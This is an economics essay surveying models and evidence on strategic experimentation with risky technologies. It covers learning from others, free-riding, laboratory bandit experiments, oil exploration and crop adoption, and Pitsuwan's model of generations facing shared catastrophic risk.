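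To see why, compare two extreme cases. A planner who knows that nothing has been set off worries about causing the entire damage by going further. A planner who knows that a catastrophe is coming worries only about making it worse. Let *D* be the damage if the catastrophe appears at stock *Q*, *D*′ the increase in damage per unit of stock, ρ the chance per unit of stock that the threshold lies just above *Q*, and π the legacy. When cutting back does little to limit the damage, the planner raises the stock until the gain from a little more equals

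[a/(a + r)] × [(1 − π)ρD + πD′]

In this case, *D*′ is small compared with ρ*D*, so a larger legacy leaves the planner with less to lose by going further. She becomes fatalistic and takes the benefits while they last. In one of Liski and Salanié's pandemic simulations, she would let infections rise to 50 if nothing had been set off and to 110 if a breakdown of the health system were certain. In a version about carbon emissions, a large enough legacy leads her to emit at the maximum rate until the catastrophe appears, even though this is certain to set one off.

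If cutting back does limit the damage, a larger legacy has the opposite effect. Suppose a unit of emissions is worth 1 when emitted, and each unit in the stock adds 2 to the damage when the catastrophe appears, which delay reduces to 1.6. Suppose also that the stock is already so high that the planner would not want to raise it further. Under Liski and Salanié's formula, she holds the stock steady if the legacy is below 1/1.6, or about 0.63. If the legacy is larger, she removes carbon from the atmosphere for a while. If no catastrophe appears, the legacy declines, and she eventually lets the stock return to its previous peak, but no higher.

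A planner who starts at a lower level may reduce the stock, wait, and then move to untried levels, so experimentation can stop and later resume. Diekert argues that his users would still experiment only once even if the collapse came with a delay. The two results are compatible because in his model a collapse destroys everything regardless of the level of use, so reducing use saves nothing.

Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had milder Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist regarded the virus as essentially uncontainable, which they interpret as a belief in a high legacy. This explanation fits their theorems only loosely. When a high legacy makes a planner fatalistic, a low one leads her to stop the rise in infections sooner, but not to reduce them. When a lockdown that reduces infections is optimal, a high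 legacy calls for a stricter one.

### Waiting for someone else's delayed result

Liski and Salanié's main model has only one decision-maker, so it does not directly address free-riding. If a delayed harm falls only on the user, a party can still learn by watching its neighbour, but slowly. In the example with one trial, the probability of harm takes five quiet periods to fall from 0.3 to 0.12, and the watcher goes without the technology in the meantime. The risk of going first also counts for less because the harm would come later. Delay therefore weakens the incentive to let others go first but does not remove it.

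If the harm falls on everyone, parties can't protect themselves by watching others, and one party's recent use may make the others fatalistic. Restraint may also spread this way. Liski and Salanié report that an earlier version of their paper has a two-country example in which one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop, sometimes with the best outcome for both. They compare this to the encouragement effect, although here the parties encourage each other to stop. They leave the general game with several players for future work.

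### A planner who cannot trust her later decisions

In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Martimort and Guillouet (2020) find a conflict even with only one decision-maker. In their model, using a technology adds to a stock that never declines. A catastrophe is possible from the start, and its probability per unit of time rises once the stock passes a tipping point.

If the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is, she uses the technology less than would be best for the present alone, and gradually reduces her use as she approaches it. After passing it, she immediately raises her use to the level that is best for the present, because further use no longer affects the risk. She does the same if she doesn't know where the tipping point is but finds out as soon as she has passed it.

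If she can't tell whether she has passed the threshold, the jump is impossible, and she also faces a commitment problem. She would like to commit to low use in the future, since this makes her more likely to survive to enjoy later benefits, but when the time comes she prefers to use more than she had planned. Her present and future selves are in effect different players, and the later ones ignore the harm to the earlier one.

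Martimort and Guillouet use this conflict to justify a version of the precautionary principle, which they define as a cap on use that cannot change for a fixed period. One of their examples is Switzerland's temporary ban on growing genetically modified crops. A cap can help if the decision-maker is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on, because she would otherwise increase her use too quickly. If she would know at once that she had passed it, a cap only postpones the benefits. The same economists later gave a different reason for early caps in *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (2026), where decision-makers have biased beliefs and a constitution cannot specify what they should do in every situation.

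### Learning that does not depend on use

In a 2018 climate model by Gerlagh and Liski, the decision-maker learns without anyone having to run trials. As Pitsuwan describes it, whether a catastrophe occurs does not depend on anyone's actions, and the decision-maker becomes more optimistic with each period that passes without one. Gerlagh and Liski use the model to find the best carbon price before and after a catastrophe.

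Learning of this kind gives nobody a reason to free-ride, because the evidence arrives at the same speed whether every party uses the technology or none does. A party may still want to wait for more evidence, as in some later models of AI adoption, but it isn't waiting for anyone else to act. In Liski and Salanié's model, by contrast, time gradually reveals the results of past experiments, but waiting doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a level that nobody has tried.

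## Evidence from laboratories and industries

A party that holds back from a risky technology may be waiting for someone else's results, but it may also be cautious, short of money or convinced that the technology is bad. An outside observer cannot tell these reasons apart. An experimenter cannot remove the other reasons but can compare people who have equal reasons for caution and differ only in whether they can learn from each other.

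### A bandit on a screen

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, made this comparison with the exponential model of Keller and colleagues. Their subjects were 100 students in Sydney, who each played six games in groups of two or three.

Each subject had a safe arm that paid 10 points a second and a risky arm that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good arm paid 2,500 points at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad arm paid nothing. Subjects could switch arms at any time and see what the rest of their group chose and earned. A game lasted two minutes on average but could end at any moment, which gave subjects the same reason to prefer early payoffs as discounting would.

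In half of the groups, the members' risky arms were either all good or all bad. In the other half, chance determined the quality of each member's arm separately, so members could see each other's results but learn nothing from them about their own arms. Both halves played with the same pre-drawn random sequences. Subjects who disliked risk or found the game confusing had no reason to behave differently in one half than in the other.

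Players with shared arms also learn faster, which gives them a reason other than free-riding to use the risky arm less. Someone learning alone should give up after about 119 seconds of trials without a success, when the probability that the arm is bad reaches 0.77. Two players with shared arms can reach that belief in 60 seconds. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared subjects at the same beliefs. They concentrated on probabilities from about 0.66 to 0.77 for pairs, and on a slightly wider range for groups of three. In these ranges, a lone player would always use the risky arm, but at least one member of a group holds back in every Markov equilibrium.

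| | Pairs, shared arms | Pairs, separate arms | Threes, shared arms | Threes, separate arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the risky arm, all beliefs | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| Use at optimistic beliefs | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Use in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one member on the risky arm | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
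| Players who followed a cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |

In the free-riding range, subjects with shared arms used the risky arm about 27 percentage points less than subjects with separate arms, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

The second row of the table is harder to explain because, at those optimistic beliefs, a player should use the risky arm whatever the others do, yet the gap was already 22 points in pairs and 30 points in groups of three. If subjects were free-riding for the reason the model gives, the gap should widen when they reach the free-riding range. It widened by a small but statistically significant amount in pairs, but not in groups of three. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that subjects may have tried to free-ride only in that range but misjudged where it was. The figures would also fit a cruder rule of letting others go first whenever their results are informative,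 which would hold back even trials that are worth running for their immediate payoff.

Average use of the risky arm was 59% for pairs with shared arms, against a prediction of about 60%, and 82% for pairs with separate arms, as predicted. The match was partly due to two offsetting errors, as subjects used the risky arm too little at the start and continued for too long. In the few games that lasted long enough to test this, subjects with separate arms still spent 66% to 76% of their time on the risky arm after the belief had passed 0.77, when they should have stopped. With shared arms, the figure was 33% to 51%. These extra trials were a mistake for the individual but could benefit the group, since a planner acting for both subjects would continue until the belief reached 0.90.

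Sharing reduced trials even beyond the lone player's cutoff. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore conclude that there was no encouragement effect, as the theory predicts for this model.

### Lone pioneers

In the best equilibrium that Hörner and colleagues found for this model, all players use the risky arm together and then all stop together. In the experiment, however, pairs with shared arms spent 63% of the time before the first success with only one member experimenting. Players switched back and forth, and few followed a cutoff, which here means moving from the risky arm to the safe one at most once. Even the 29% in the table overstates the support for the theory, because 30 of the 35 cases behind it came from two games that gave players little reason to switch. One game ended after 32 seconds, and in the other a player could succeed after only nine seconds.

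Hoelzemann and Klein think this behaviour is closer to the Markov equilibria in which players take turns, particularly in pairs. They find it puzzling, because the best equilibrium is much simpler to play and pays slightly more. The subjects with separate arms had no trouble following a cutoff. Perhaps taking turns appealed to people as a way to share a burden. The design may also have encouraged turn-taking, since subjects could not split their time between the arms as players do in the symmetric equilibrium.

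The experiment used eye tracking to check whether the subjects understood where their information came from. In pairs, 87% of a subject's glances at the results went to her own when the arms were separate, compared with 61% when they were shared. Subjects with shared arms also earned more, though in pairs the difference was only marginally significant.

The stakes in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment were tiny. A hundred points were worth one Australian dollar, and they paid each subject for only one of the six games. In theory, moving from isolated play to the planner's solution would earn each member of a pair an extra 94 cents in that game, and the difference between the best equilibrium and taking turns was about 10 cents. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people notice when others' results are useful and respond by running fewer trials, but weaker evidence about how they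 would choose between equilibria if a lot of money, or someone's safety, depended on it.

### When it is clear who should go first

In *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016) studied a simpler two-player, two-period game in which it is always clear who should go first. The figures below come from their 2009 working paper, *Be My Guinea Pig*, in which 52 students each played 20 rounds.

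The risky option was three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, and each red ball drawn paid $5. The safe option paid $4, $8 or $12, and both players knew each other's amount. If every mix of balls is equally likely, three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so a player with a safe $4 should draw immediately. A player with a safe $12 should not, because even after three red balls, drawing again would be worth only $12 on average.

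For a player with a safe $8, drawing first costs 50 cents on average, but the information is worth $1.25 in the second period. She should draw unless her partner is going to, in which case she does better to watch.

Players with a safe $8 drew first in 22% of cases when their partner had a safe $4, and in 47% when their partner had a safe $12. Their own safe payoff and uncertainty were the same in both situations, so neither caution nor confusion about the urn can easily explain the difference. They held back more when they could expect their partner to supply the information.

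But the theory predicts 0% and 100%, and the larger error was running too few trials. When nobody else was going to draw, these players turned down a worthwhile trial 53% of the time, and many never ran it in any round. They seem to have undervalued information, whoever produced it. The abstract of the 2016 article also reports both a strategic effect and a bias towards too little experimentation.

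Hoelzemann and Klein note that the subjects did not know how likely each mix of balls was, so a dislike of unknown odds could account for their reluctance. That would help explain the 53%, but not why the partner's safe payoff mattered. Hoelzemann and Klein also cite experiments by Anderson and by Hudja and Woods in which people explored too little even when they had nobody to learn from. A shortage of trials therefore does not by itself show that people are free-riding. A policy of keeping results secret might discourage free-riders from waiting, but it would not lead people who undervalue information to experiment more.

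In the second period, players with a safe $4, nearly all of whom had drawn in the first, drew again in 38% of the cases where they had seen too few red balls to justify it. More generally, players tended to repeat their first choice whatever the evidence. If users of a dangerous technology behave in the same way, early adopters may be slow to respond to a warning. But the mistake cost little in this game. After three draws without a red ball, drawing again was worth $3, which is $1 less than the safe option.

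### Groups that did more than the theory predicts

Two later experiments found more experimentation than the theory predicts. Kwon (2020) tested a version of the exponential model in which a group should produce no more information than one person alone. According to an abstract in the University of Melbourne's *Experimental Economics Seminar* listing, the design made the correct belief trivial to calculate, which removes one source of error. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, reports that Kwon's groups kept experimenting at more pessimistic beliefs than predicted, and so produced more information than individuals did.

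Brütt's own experiment, based on Bonatti and Hörner's model of teamwork in *Collaborating*, tested whether making effort visible helps. In one version, 192 students worked in pairs on a project that had a 50% chance of being hopeless. In each of two stages they could invest up to €2, and a breakthrough paid both partners €13. As in *Collaborating*, partners who can see each other's effort should in theory hold back at first, to avoid discouraging each other.

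| | Predicted first stage | Actual first stage | Predicted second stage | Actual second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort hidden | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Effort visible | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of the budget for each stage. Across both stages, students whose effort was hidden planned to invest about as much as the theory predicts, but much earlier, so there was little of the delay that is the model's main prediction. Making effort visible increased early investment instead of reducing it, although the difference over all 30 rounds was only marginally significant (p = 0.058).

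Brütt also asked the students what they believed, which let her check each step of the theory. Students did become more pessimistic when their partner's visible effort failed, and those who were more pessimistic invested less in the second stage. They also expected their partners to react this way, but they did not hold back because of it. Brütt's explanation is that when effort is visible, people can lead by example and establish a norm of working hard.

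The partners in this experiment shared the reward, so the results do not isolate the effect of information. Generosity probably matters less when each user bears her own losses. Still, if people copy those they can see, a register of use might increase trials by more than Bonatti and Hörner's bad-news model predicts.

### Neighbouring wells and new seeds

Oil companies have far more at stake than students. A company considering an exploratory well can learn a good deal from a well on the next tract, because neighbouring tracts often have similar geology. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) examines leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1980. A company generally had five years to start drilling before it lost the lease.

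If the owners of neighbouring tracts coordinated, they could drill one well early and use the result to decide whether to drill on the other tracts. Hendricks and Porter found that the timing of drilling fitted a model of rivals waiting for each other better than a model of cooperation. Drilling increased again as leases neared expiry, as one would expect if companies had been waiting for a neighbour's result until they ran out of time.

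However, a deadline can produce this pattern without any free-riding, because even a company with no neighbours might postpone an expensive well in case oil prices rise. In *Estimating strategic interactions in petroleum exploration*, Lin (2009) tried to avoid this problem by using the timing of the neighbours' leases. A neighbour whose lease is about to expire has to drill soon, regardless of what the company next door does. Lin found no evidence that companies in the Gulf adjusted their exploration to what their neighbours did, so the best-known industrial example of waiting for others' results is in some dispute.

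In *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, Hodgson estimated the cost of free-riding. He fitted a model of companies' drilling decisions to data from the UK North Sea, then used it to simulate their decisions under different rules. In one version of the working paper, removing the incentive to free-ride brings exploration forward by about a year and raises the industry's surplus by 31%. Letting information flow perfectly between companies raises the surplus by 38%.

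The simulations also show a trade-off in choosing a rule for publishing well data. If results stay confidential for longer, companies have less to gain by waiting and drill sooner, but each learns less from the others' wells. The estimates assume that companies weigh the value of waiting roughly as the theory describes. They are useful for measuring the cost of free-riding if that assumption holds, but less useful for testing it.

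*Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) uses a survey that followed the same Indian farming households for three years around 1970, during the Green Revolution. New varieties of wheat and rice could yield much more than traditional ones, but farmers did not yet know how best to grow them. A farmer's profit from the new seeds rose with her own experience and with her neighbours'. The estimates imply that farmers did not fully count the benefit to the village when they decided how much to plant. This is the informational externality in Klein's example of the two farmers.

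Farmers in these field studies faced real stakes, but researchers could not observe what they believed. A household that plants little may be waiting to see the neighbours' harvest, or it may lack the money to buy fertilizer or get through a bad year. Neighbours also share soil, weather and traders, so they may do well at the same time without learning from each other. Foster and Rosenzweig tracked the same households over time, which let them account for fixed differences between households but not for differences that change from year to year.

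### Where the news is bad

Nearly all of this evidence concerns profitability. The subjects were looking for a success, the oil companies for oil, and the farmers for a better harvest. Tests of free-riding on other people's safety records are hard to find. The main predictions of *Breakdowns* (accelerating use and an encouragement effect) seem largely untested.

The results on good news do not carry over easily to dangerous technologies. Hoelzemann and Klein's subjects started with a belief that made the risky arm worth using for its immediate payoff, so starting the trials required no sacrifice. With a dangerous technology, the difficulty comes at the beginning, when someone has to accept an expected loss before there is any record. The closest laboratory counterpart is the player with a safe $8 whose partner was not going to draw. She had to give up 50 cents on average to learn something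 worth more than that, and usually declined. But the worst that could happen to her was to earn nothing in that period, which is far less serious than an accident.

Vaccines provide a more direct example of people waiting for a safety record. In December 2020, as Covid-19 vaccination was beginning in the United States, 39% of adults told the health-policy organization KFF, in its *COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor*, that they would wait to see how the vaccine worked for other people. By March 2021 this had fallen to 17%. The fall is consistent with uneventful vaccinations reassuring those who were watching, but officials and doctors were also trying to persuade them. Doses were scarce in those months, so many who were waiting could not have gone first anyway. Nor can we tell from the survey whether people would have accepted the vaccine sooner if there had been nobody to watch.

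*The Illusion of Sustainability* (Kremer and Miguel 2007) has better evidence on how people respond to others' experience with a drug. A deworming programme in rural Kenya reached schools in random order, so some families happened to know more people whose children had already been treated. These families were less likely to accept the treatment. Kremer and Miguel think the families had learned that the drug did less for the person taking it than they had hoped, since much of the benefit goes to others through reduced infection. Side effects may also have put some of them off. The random order makes it fairly clear that the families were responding to other people's trials, but not whether they were responding to news of harm or of disappointing benefits.

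## 2022: catastrophes that harm everyone

People who worried about a vaccine's side effects protected themselves by waiting to see how it worked for others. Waiting wouldn't have protected them from an engineered virus that escaped from a laboratory, or from an attempt to cool the climate that went wrong. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady assume that each party's accidents harm only that party.

In 2022 Pitsuwan changed that assumption so that an accident harms everyone alive. He also replaced neighbouring firms with a sequence of generations, but kept the idea that a single accident proves a technology dangerous. His examples include artificial intelligence, geoengineering and risky experiments on pathogens.

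### Young users, old bystanders

Each generation in Pitsuwan's model lives for two periods and decides only once, when young, whether to use the technology. Using it brings a benefit *s*, and abstaining brings nothing. When old, the generation no longer benefits from the technology but can still be harmed if the next generation's use causes a catastrophe. A dangerous technology causes a catastrophe with probability λ in each period of use, and each of the two living generations then loses 1. In the main version of the model, the damage lasts for one period.

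As before, *p* is the belief that the technology is dangerous. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a generation gives to its old age relative to its youth. Write *a* = 1 if the young use the technology and *a* = 0 if they abstain, and let *p*′ and *a*′ be the belief and the decision one period later. The expected payoff of the young is then

(s − pλ)a − δ(1 − pλa)p′λa′

The first part is the benefit minus the risk in youth. The second is the risk in old age, which exists only if the next generation uses the technology. Pitsuwan assumes that λ is greater than *s*, so nobody uses a technology that has already caused a catastrophe.

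He points out that this reverses the usual conflict between generations. In models of public debt or climate change, the old take the risks and the young bear the consequences later. Here the young take the risks, while the old care only about avoiding a disaster because they have no careers or profits left to pursue.

### Caution and haste

In the numerical examples below, *s* is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, so the myopic cutoff, *s*/λ, is 0.5. Concern about old age can move the cutoff in either direction, depending on what the next generation will do.

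Suppose the belief is 0.45 and the next generation will use the technology only if the present one has used it safely. Today's young gain 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.01 from using it. If they use it and no catastrophe occurs, the belief falls to about 0.40 and the next generation uses it too. By then today's young are old, and a catastrophe would still harm them though they no longer benefit from the technology. If δ is 0.9, this risk lowers their expected payoff by 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.065, more than six times what they gain. They therefore abstain, and the next generation, whose belief is still 0.45, abstains for the same reason.

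Expecting others to follow encouraged a party to start in *Breakdowns*, but here it discourages the young from starting, because the followers put them at risk.

Now suppose the belief is 0.55 and the next generation will use the technology unless there has been an accident. Using it gives the young an expected loss of 0.01 today. But their expected loss over both periods is 0.089 if they use it and 0.099, all in old age, if they abstain, so they use it. Pitsuwan explains this as a wish to pre-empt the next generation. If their successors are going to endanger the world anyway, the young might as well have some of the benefit.

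This explanation leaves out an important step. The next generation's plans don't affect the benefit of 0.1 or the risk today, but they do change the consequence of an accident. If the technology fails now, the next generation will abandon it, and today's users will be spared a second catastrophe when they are old. An accident now has an 11% chance of happening and would remove a later risk worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the expected gain is about 0.02. If the next generation were going to ignore accidents, this gain would disappear and the cutoff would go back to 0.5, so haste, like caution, depends on what the next generation learns.

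The same reasoning gives a cutoff for each case.

| What the next generation will do | The young use the technology if *p* is at most | With δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Use it only after a safe trial | s / {λ[1 + δ(1 − λ)]} | 0.291 |
| Abstain in any case | s/λ | 0.500 |
| Use it unless there is an accident | s / [λ(1 − δλ)] | 0.610 |

Pitsuwan looks for equilibria in which every generation uses the same cutoff, and finds a range of them. The highest cutoff is 0.610, the figure in the last row. The lowest is above 0.291, because caution works only if a safe trial would change the next generation's decision.

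To see why, suppose all generations are supposed to abstain at beliefs above 0.40, and the belief is 0.49. A safe trial would lower it only to 0.435, so the next generation would still abstain. The young could then use the technology for a small expected gain without encouraging anyone, and the rule would break down. The lowest cutoff that avoids this problem is the belief that follows a safe trial at 0.5, which is

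(s/λ)(1 − λ)/(1 − s)

or 0.444 in the example. If the figure in the first row of the table is higher than this, as it is when δ is below about 0.16, it becomes the bottom of the range instead.

Which equilibrium the generations reach depends partly on their expectations. At a belief of 0.55, everyone abstains if the shared cutoff is 0.5, and everyone uses the technology until the first accident if the shared cutoff is 0.6. The first generation would prefer that everyone abstained, since it would then get 0 instead of −0.089. But it can't commit the next generation to abstaining, and if it expects that generation to use the technology, it does better to use it too.

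### The planner's patience

The planner adds up the benefits and losses of all generations, multiplying by δ for each period of delay. A safe technology yields *s* in every period forever, which is worth *s*/(1 − δ). A dangerous one also yields *s* in each period of use, but it causes the two living generations an average loss of 2λ per period, and its use ends with the first accident. Its total expected net loss is (2λ − *s*)/(1 − δ + δλ).

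The planner's cutoff is the belief at which the chance of the gain just offsets the chance of the loss:

p = (s/λ)(δλ + 1 − δ) / [δs + 2(1 − δ)]

The table applies this to three discount factors.

| Discount factor | Value if safe | Loss if dangerous | Planner's cutoff | Equilibrium cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.444 to 0.556 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.483 | 0.444 to 0.610 |
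| 0.99 | 10.0 | 1.44 | 0.874 | 0.444 to 0.623 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, every equilibrium has over-experimentation. At a belief of 0.35, for example, every generation uses the technology until there is an accident, which leaves society 0.045 worse off than if nobody had ever used it. The young count the damage to themselves but ignore the equal damage to the old.

With a discount factor of 0.99, every equilibrium has under-experimentation. At a belief of 0.7 that the technology is dangerous, nobody uses it, although the planner would expect a gain of about 2.0 from trying it. The planner expects a gain because a safe technology would benefit all later generations, while a dangerous one would cause only one catastrophe before everyone gave it up.

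With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner's cutoff falls inside the range, so there is an equilibrium in which selfish, short-lived generations do exactly what the planner would want. Pitsuwan calls this remarkable but sensitive. In the example it can happen only if the discount factor δ is between 0.875 and about 0.950. If a period is thirty years, that means discounting the future by between 0.17% and 0.45% a year. Even then, the generations might settle on a different equilibrium, and the model gives no reason to expect the one the planner would want.

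The last column of the table hardly changes from row to row, while the planner's cutoff triples. Whether the generations experiment too much or too little therefore depends mostly on how much weight the planner gives to people not yet born. Pitsuwan uses a single δ for both a person's concern for her own old age and society's concern for later generations, but separating them would make little difference. If the generations had a discount factor of 0.5 and the planner one of 0.99, the equilibrium cutoffs would be 0.444 to 0.556 and the planner's would still be 0.874.

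The number of bystanders matters much more. The model has one bystander for each user. Pitsuwan mentions a variant with three living generations, in which the users' behaviour stays the same but the planner counts another victim. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the planner's cutoff from 0.483 to 0.359, so every equilibrium has over-experimentation. If a catastrophe harmed ten generations' worth of people for each generation that benefited from the technology, the planner's cutoff would be 0.128. Few people work on dangerous pathogens and almost everyone could catch one, so the main version probably understates over-experimentation.

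The case for over-experimentation is also slightly weaker because the lower limit of 0.444 comes from requiring a single cutoff to work at every possible belief. A society that starts at a belief of 0.40 never reaches 0.49, where the rule failed. With a discount factor of 0.5, such a society could sustain abstention, because the young would gain 0.020 today from using the technology but expect to lose 0.032 in old age. At beliefs below 0.357, even the threat of this later loss is too weak to deter use, so over-experimentation between 0.286 and 0.357 is unavoidable.

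Pitsuwan acknowledges that there may be equilibria outside the class he studies. Restricting the class of equilibria mattered a great deal in the games of Hörner and colleagues.

### An end date, a vote and permanent damage

Pitsuwan varies the model in several ways. The table compares three of his variants with the main version, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| Version | Planner's cutoff | Equilibrium cutoffs |
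|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.483 | 0.444 to 0.610 |
| Harm to the user only | 0.737 | 0.500 |
| Equal votes for young and old | 0.483 | 0.211 to 0.275 |
| Permanent damage | 0.067 | 0.222 to 0.291 |

He also considers a world with a fixed end date. The last young generation has no successors, so it uses the myopic cutoff of 0.5. The generation before it does best with the same cutoff. At beliefs below 0.5, its successor will use the technology anyway. At beliefs above 0.5, using it would bring a loss today and might encourage its successor to use it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, so the range shrinks to a single point, however distant the end is.

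Pitsuwan compares this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can survive if the game has no end but unravels if the players know which round is the last. Because the myopic equilibrium exists for every discount factor, with or without an end date, he thinks one could argue that it is the most likely outcome. In the example, it matches the planner's choice only when δ is about 0.909. The result also requires everyone to know the end date. If the world instead had some chance of ending in each period, the effect would be like that of a lower discount factor, which would narrow the range but not eliminate it.

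#### Giving the old a vote

If the young take too many risks because they ignore the old, an obvious remedy is to give the old a say. Pitsuwan supposes that society weighs the interests of the two living generations, giving the young a share π of political power. π is 1 in the main version, where the young have all the power, and one half when the generations have equal votes.

Giving the two generations equal votes leads to too much caution at every discount factor. Even at a discount factor of 0.5, where the young deciding alone take too many risks, the equilibrium cutoffs fall to between 0.211 and 0.263, below the planner's 0.286. Together the two generations count all of the present harm, but neither counts the value of a safe trial to people born later.

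A smaller share for the old can do better. Pitsuwan gives a formula for a division of power that makes the planner's cutoff an equilibrium:

π = (δλ + 1 − δ) / [δs + 2(1 − δ)]

With a discount factor of 0.5, the formula implies that the young should have about 57% of the power and the old 43%. At 0.9, the young should have about 97%. At 0.99, the formula gives the young a share of 1.75, which is impossible. In that case the generations are already too cautious, and giving the old more votes would make them more so. The unborn could correct the problem, but they have no vote.

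#### When the damage never ends

In the main version, a catastrophe lasts only one period, which is a mild assumption for a paper about catastrophic risk. Making the damage permanent reverses the effect of patience, so that a more patient planner is more cautious rather than less. Her cutoff is 0.146 with a discount factor of 0.5, 0.067 with 0.9 and 0.050 with 0.99.

The reason is easiest to see if the planner gives all generations equal weight. A dangerous technology is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, so the exact hazard rate then doesn't matter. She compares a gain of 0.1 per period forever with a loss of 2 per period forever, and accepts the gamble only if a safe technology is at least twenty times as likely as a dangerous one.

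The young are much less cautious because they expect to live through only two periods of the damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, their cutoff is at least 0.222, more than three times the planner's. At a belief of 0.2, they would use the technology in every equilibrium, while the planner would forbid it. In this example society experiments too much at every discount factor, so the finding that patient societies run too few trials depends on catastrophes being temporary.

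But they don't have to pass very quickly. The equilibrium range is the same for any damage that lasts at least two periods, because today's young will not be alive in the third. The planner's cutoff is 0.298, just above the range, if the damage lasts two periods. It falls to roughly the bottom of the range if the damage lasts three periods, and to 0.154 if it lasts five.

When damage is long-lasting, the expectation that others will go ahead still makes the young somewhat bolder. A generation that counted both periods of damage from its own use, and expected its successors to abstain, would have a cutoff of *s*/[λ(1 + δ)], or 0.263, whereas the top of the range is 0.291. Pitsuwan says that haste disappears in this case because the whole range is below the original myopic cutoff of 0.5, but that cutoff is no longer the right comparison because it counts only one period of damage.

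Even in this version, people survive to record the catastrophe and warn their successors. Extinction would require a different model.

### Is anyone free-riding?

Pitsuwan writes that standard models produce too little experimentation because parties free-ride on each other's information, and that in his model the incentive to be the first to use the technology offsets this effect. The claim about his own model is misleading, because although its generations sometimes run too few trials, they aren't waiting for anyone else's results.

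The version in which only the user suffers shows this most clearly. Each generation then has no stake in what happens after its youth, and it uses the technology at beliefs below 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner would use it at beliefs up to 0.737, so the generations experiment too little. But a generation on its own would also choose 0.5, so taking away the others' trials would not make it run more of its own.

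In the breakthrough model of Keller and colleagues, by contrast, a party holds back because someone else may provide the answer in time for that party to use it. Pitsuwan's generations decide only once, so whatever they or their successors learn from a trial comes too late for them to use. Later in his paper, he gives this explanation himself, saying that generations are short-lived and unwilling to make a sacrifice now for a benefit that others will receive.

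Adding shared harm does not introduce free-riding either. When the young expect the next generation to use the technology, they become more willing to use it themselves, and their cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.610. A free-rider would become less willing. When the young do hold back, they do so because their own safe trial would encourage someone else, not because they hope to get information for free.

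*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction. It studies customers who each choose once between two products after reading earlier reviews. These customers tend to pick whichever currently looks better, and with some probability nearly all of them end up with the worse product. The paper contrasts them with the long-lived parties of Bolton and Harris, who do explore but would rather leave that to others.

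One can defend the broader use of "free-riding". *Designing Social Learning* (2024) also studies people who leave before they can benefit from what they discover, and it describes free-riding among long-lived parties as fundamentally similar to the problem in its own model. In both cases, a trial produces knowledge for other people, and the person who runs it ignores the others' gain. A planner would see the same shortage of trials and might not care about the reason.

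The reason does matter for choosing a remedy. Keeping results confidential for longer may lead oil companies to drill sooner if they are waiting for results from a neighbour's well. It would not speed up Pitsuwan's generations when only the user suffers, because they were not waiting for results, and it would stop later generations from learning.

A subsidy would work better. Suppose the belief is 0.6, harm falls only on the user, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first generation expects to lose 0.020 by using the technology. If its trial is safe, the second generation expects to lose 0.009. After another safe trial, the belief falls to 0.490, and later generations would use the technology without a subsidy. Payments totalling less than 0.03 would be enough to start trials with an expected value to society of 0.186.

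Subsidies cost so little in this example because everyone sees the result of every trial. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) examines a harder case, in which short-lived people have private information. A planner can offer them payments and choose what to tell them about earlier decisions. If learning is inefficient without the planner's help, no finite budget can make it efficient, because she would have to make substantial payments to infinitely many people.

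When harm is shared, even the cheap subsidy could be a mistake, because it would encourage trials whether or not the planner wanted them. At a belief of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, she would not want them.

### A hazard that everyone knows

In the model, all generations hold the same belief, the hazard rate never changes, and every generation knows that rate exactly. Each of these assumptions affects the results.

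In an appendix, Pitsuwan works through a two-generation version in which the hazard can differ between generations and the young can use the technology at partial intensity. Suppose the belief is 0.5, the benefit is again 0.1, neither generation discounts the future, and the hazard is 0.19 for the first generation and 0.21 for the second. The first generation would gain slightly from full use, but a safe record would then persuade the second to use the technology too. The first generation therefore does best to stop at about 48% of full use, the most it can use while keeping the evidence of safety too weak to persuade the second to start.

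If the two hazards are swapped, the second generation will use the technology regardless. The first generation therefore uses it fully too, although it expects to lose 0.005 in its youth by doing so. It goes ahead even though a society that was getting better at handling the technology would have good reason to wait.

The hazard could also depend on how much people use the technology. Pitsuwan suggests, but does not solve, a version in which each use raises the hazard towards 1 and each period of abstention lowers it towards *s*. Suppose a trial moves the hazard 5% of the way towards 1. Starting from a hazard of 0.2 and a belief of 0.5 that the technology is dangerous, a safe trial would lower the belief to 0.444 but raise the hazard to 0.24. The chance of an accident in the next trial would rise from 10% to 10.7%, so the next generation would have more reason to avoid the technology despite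 being less worried that it was dangerous.

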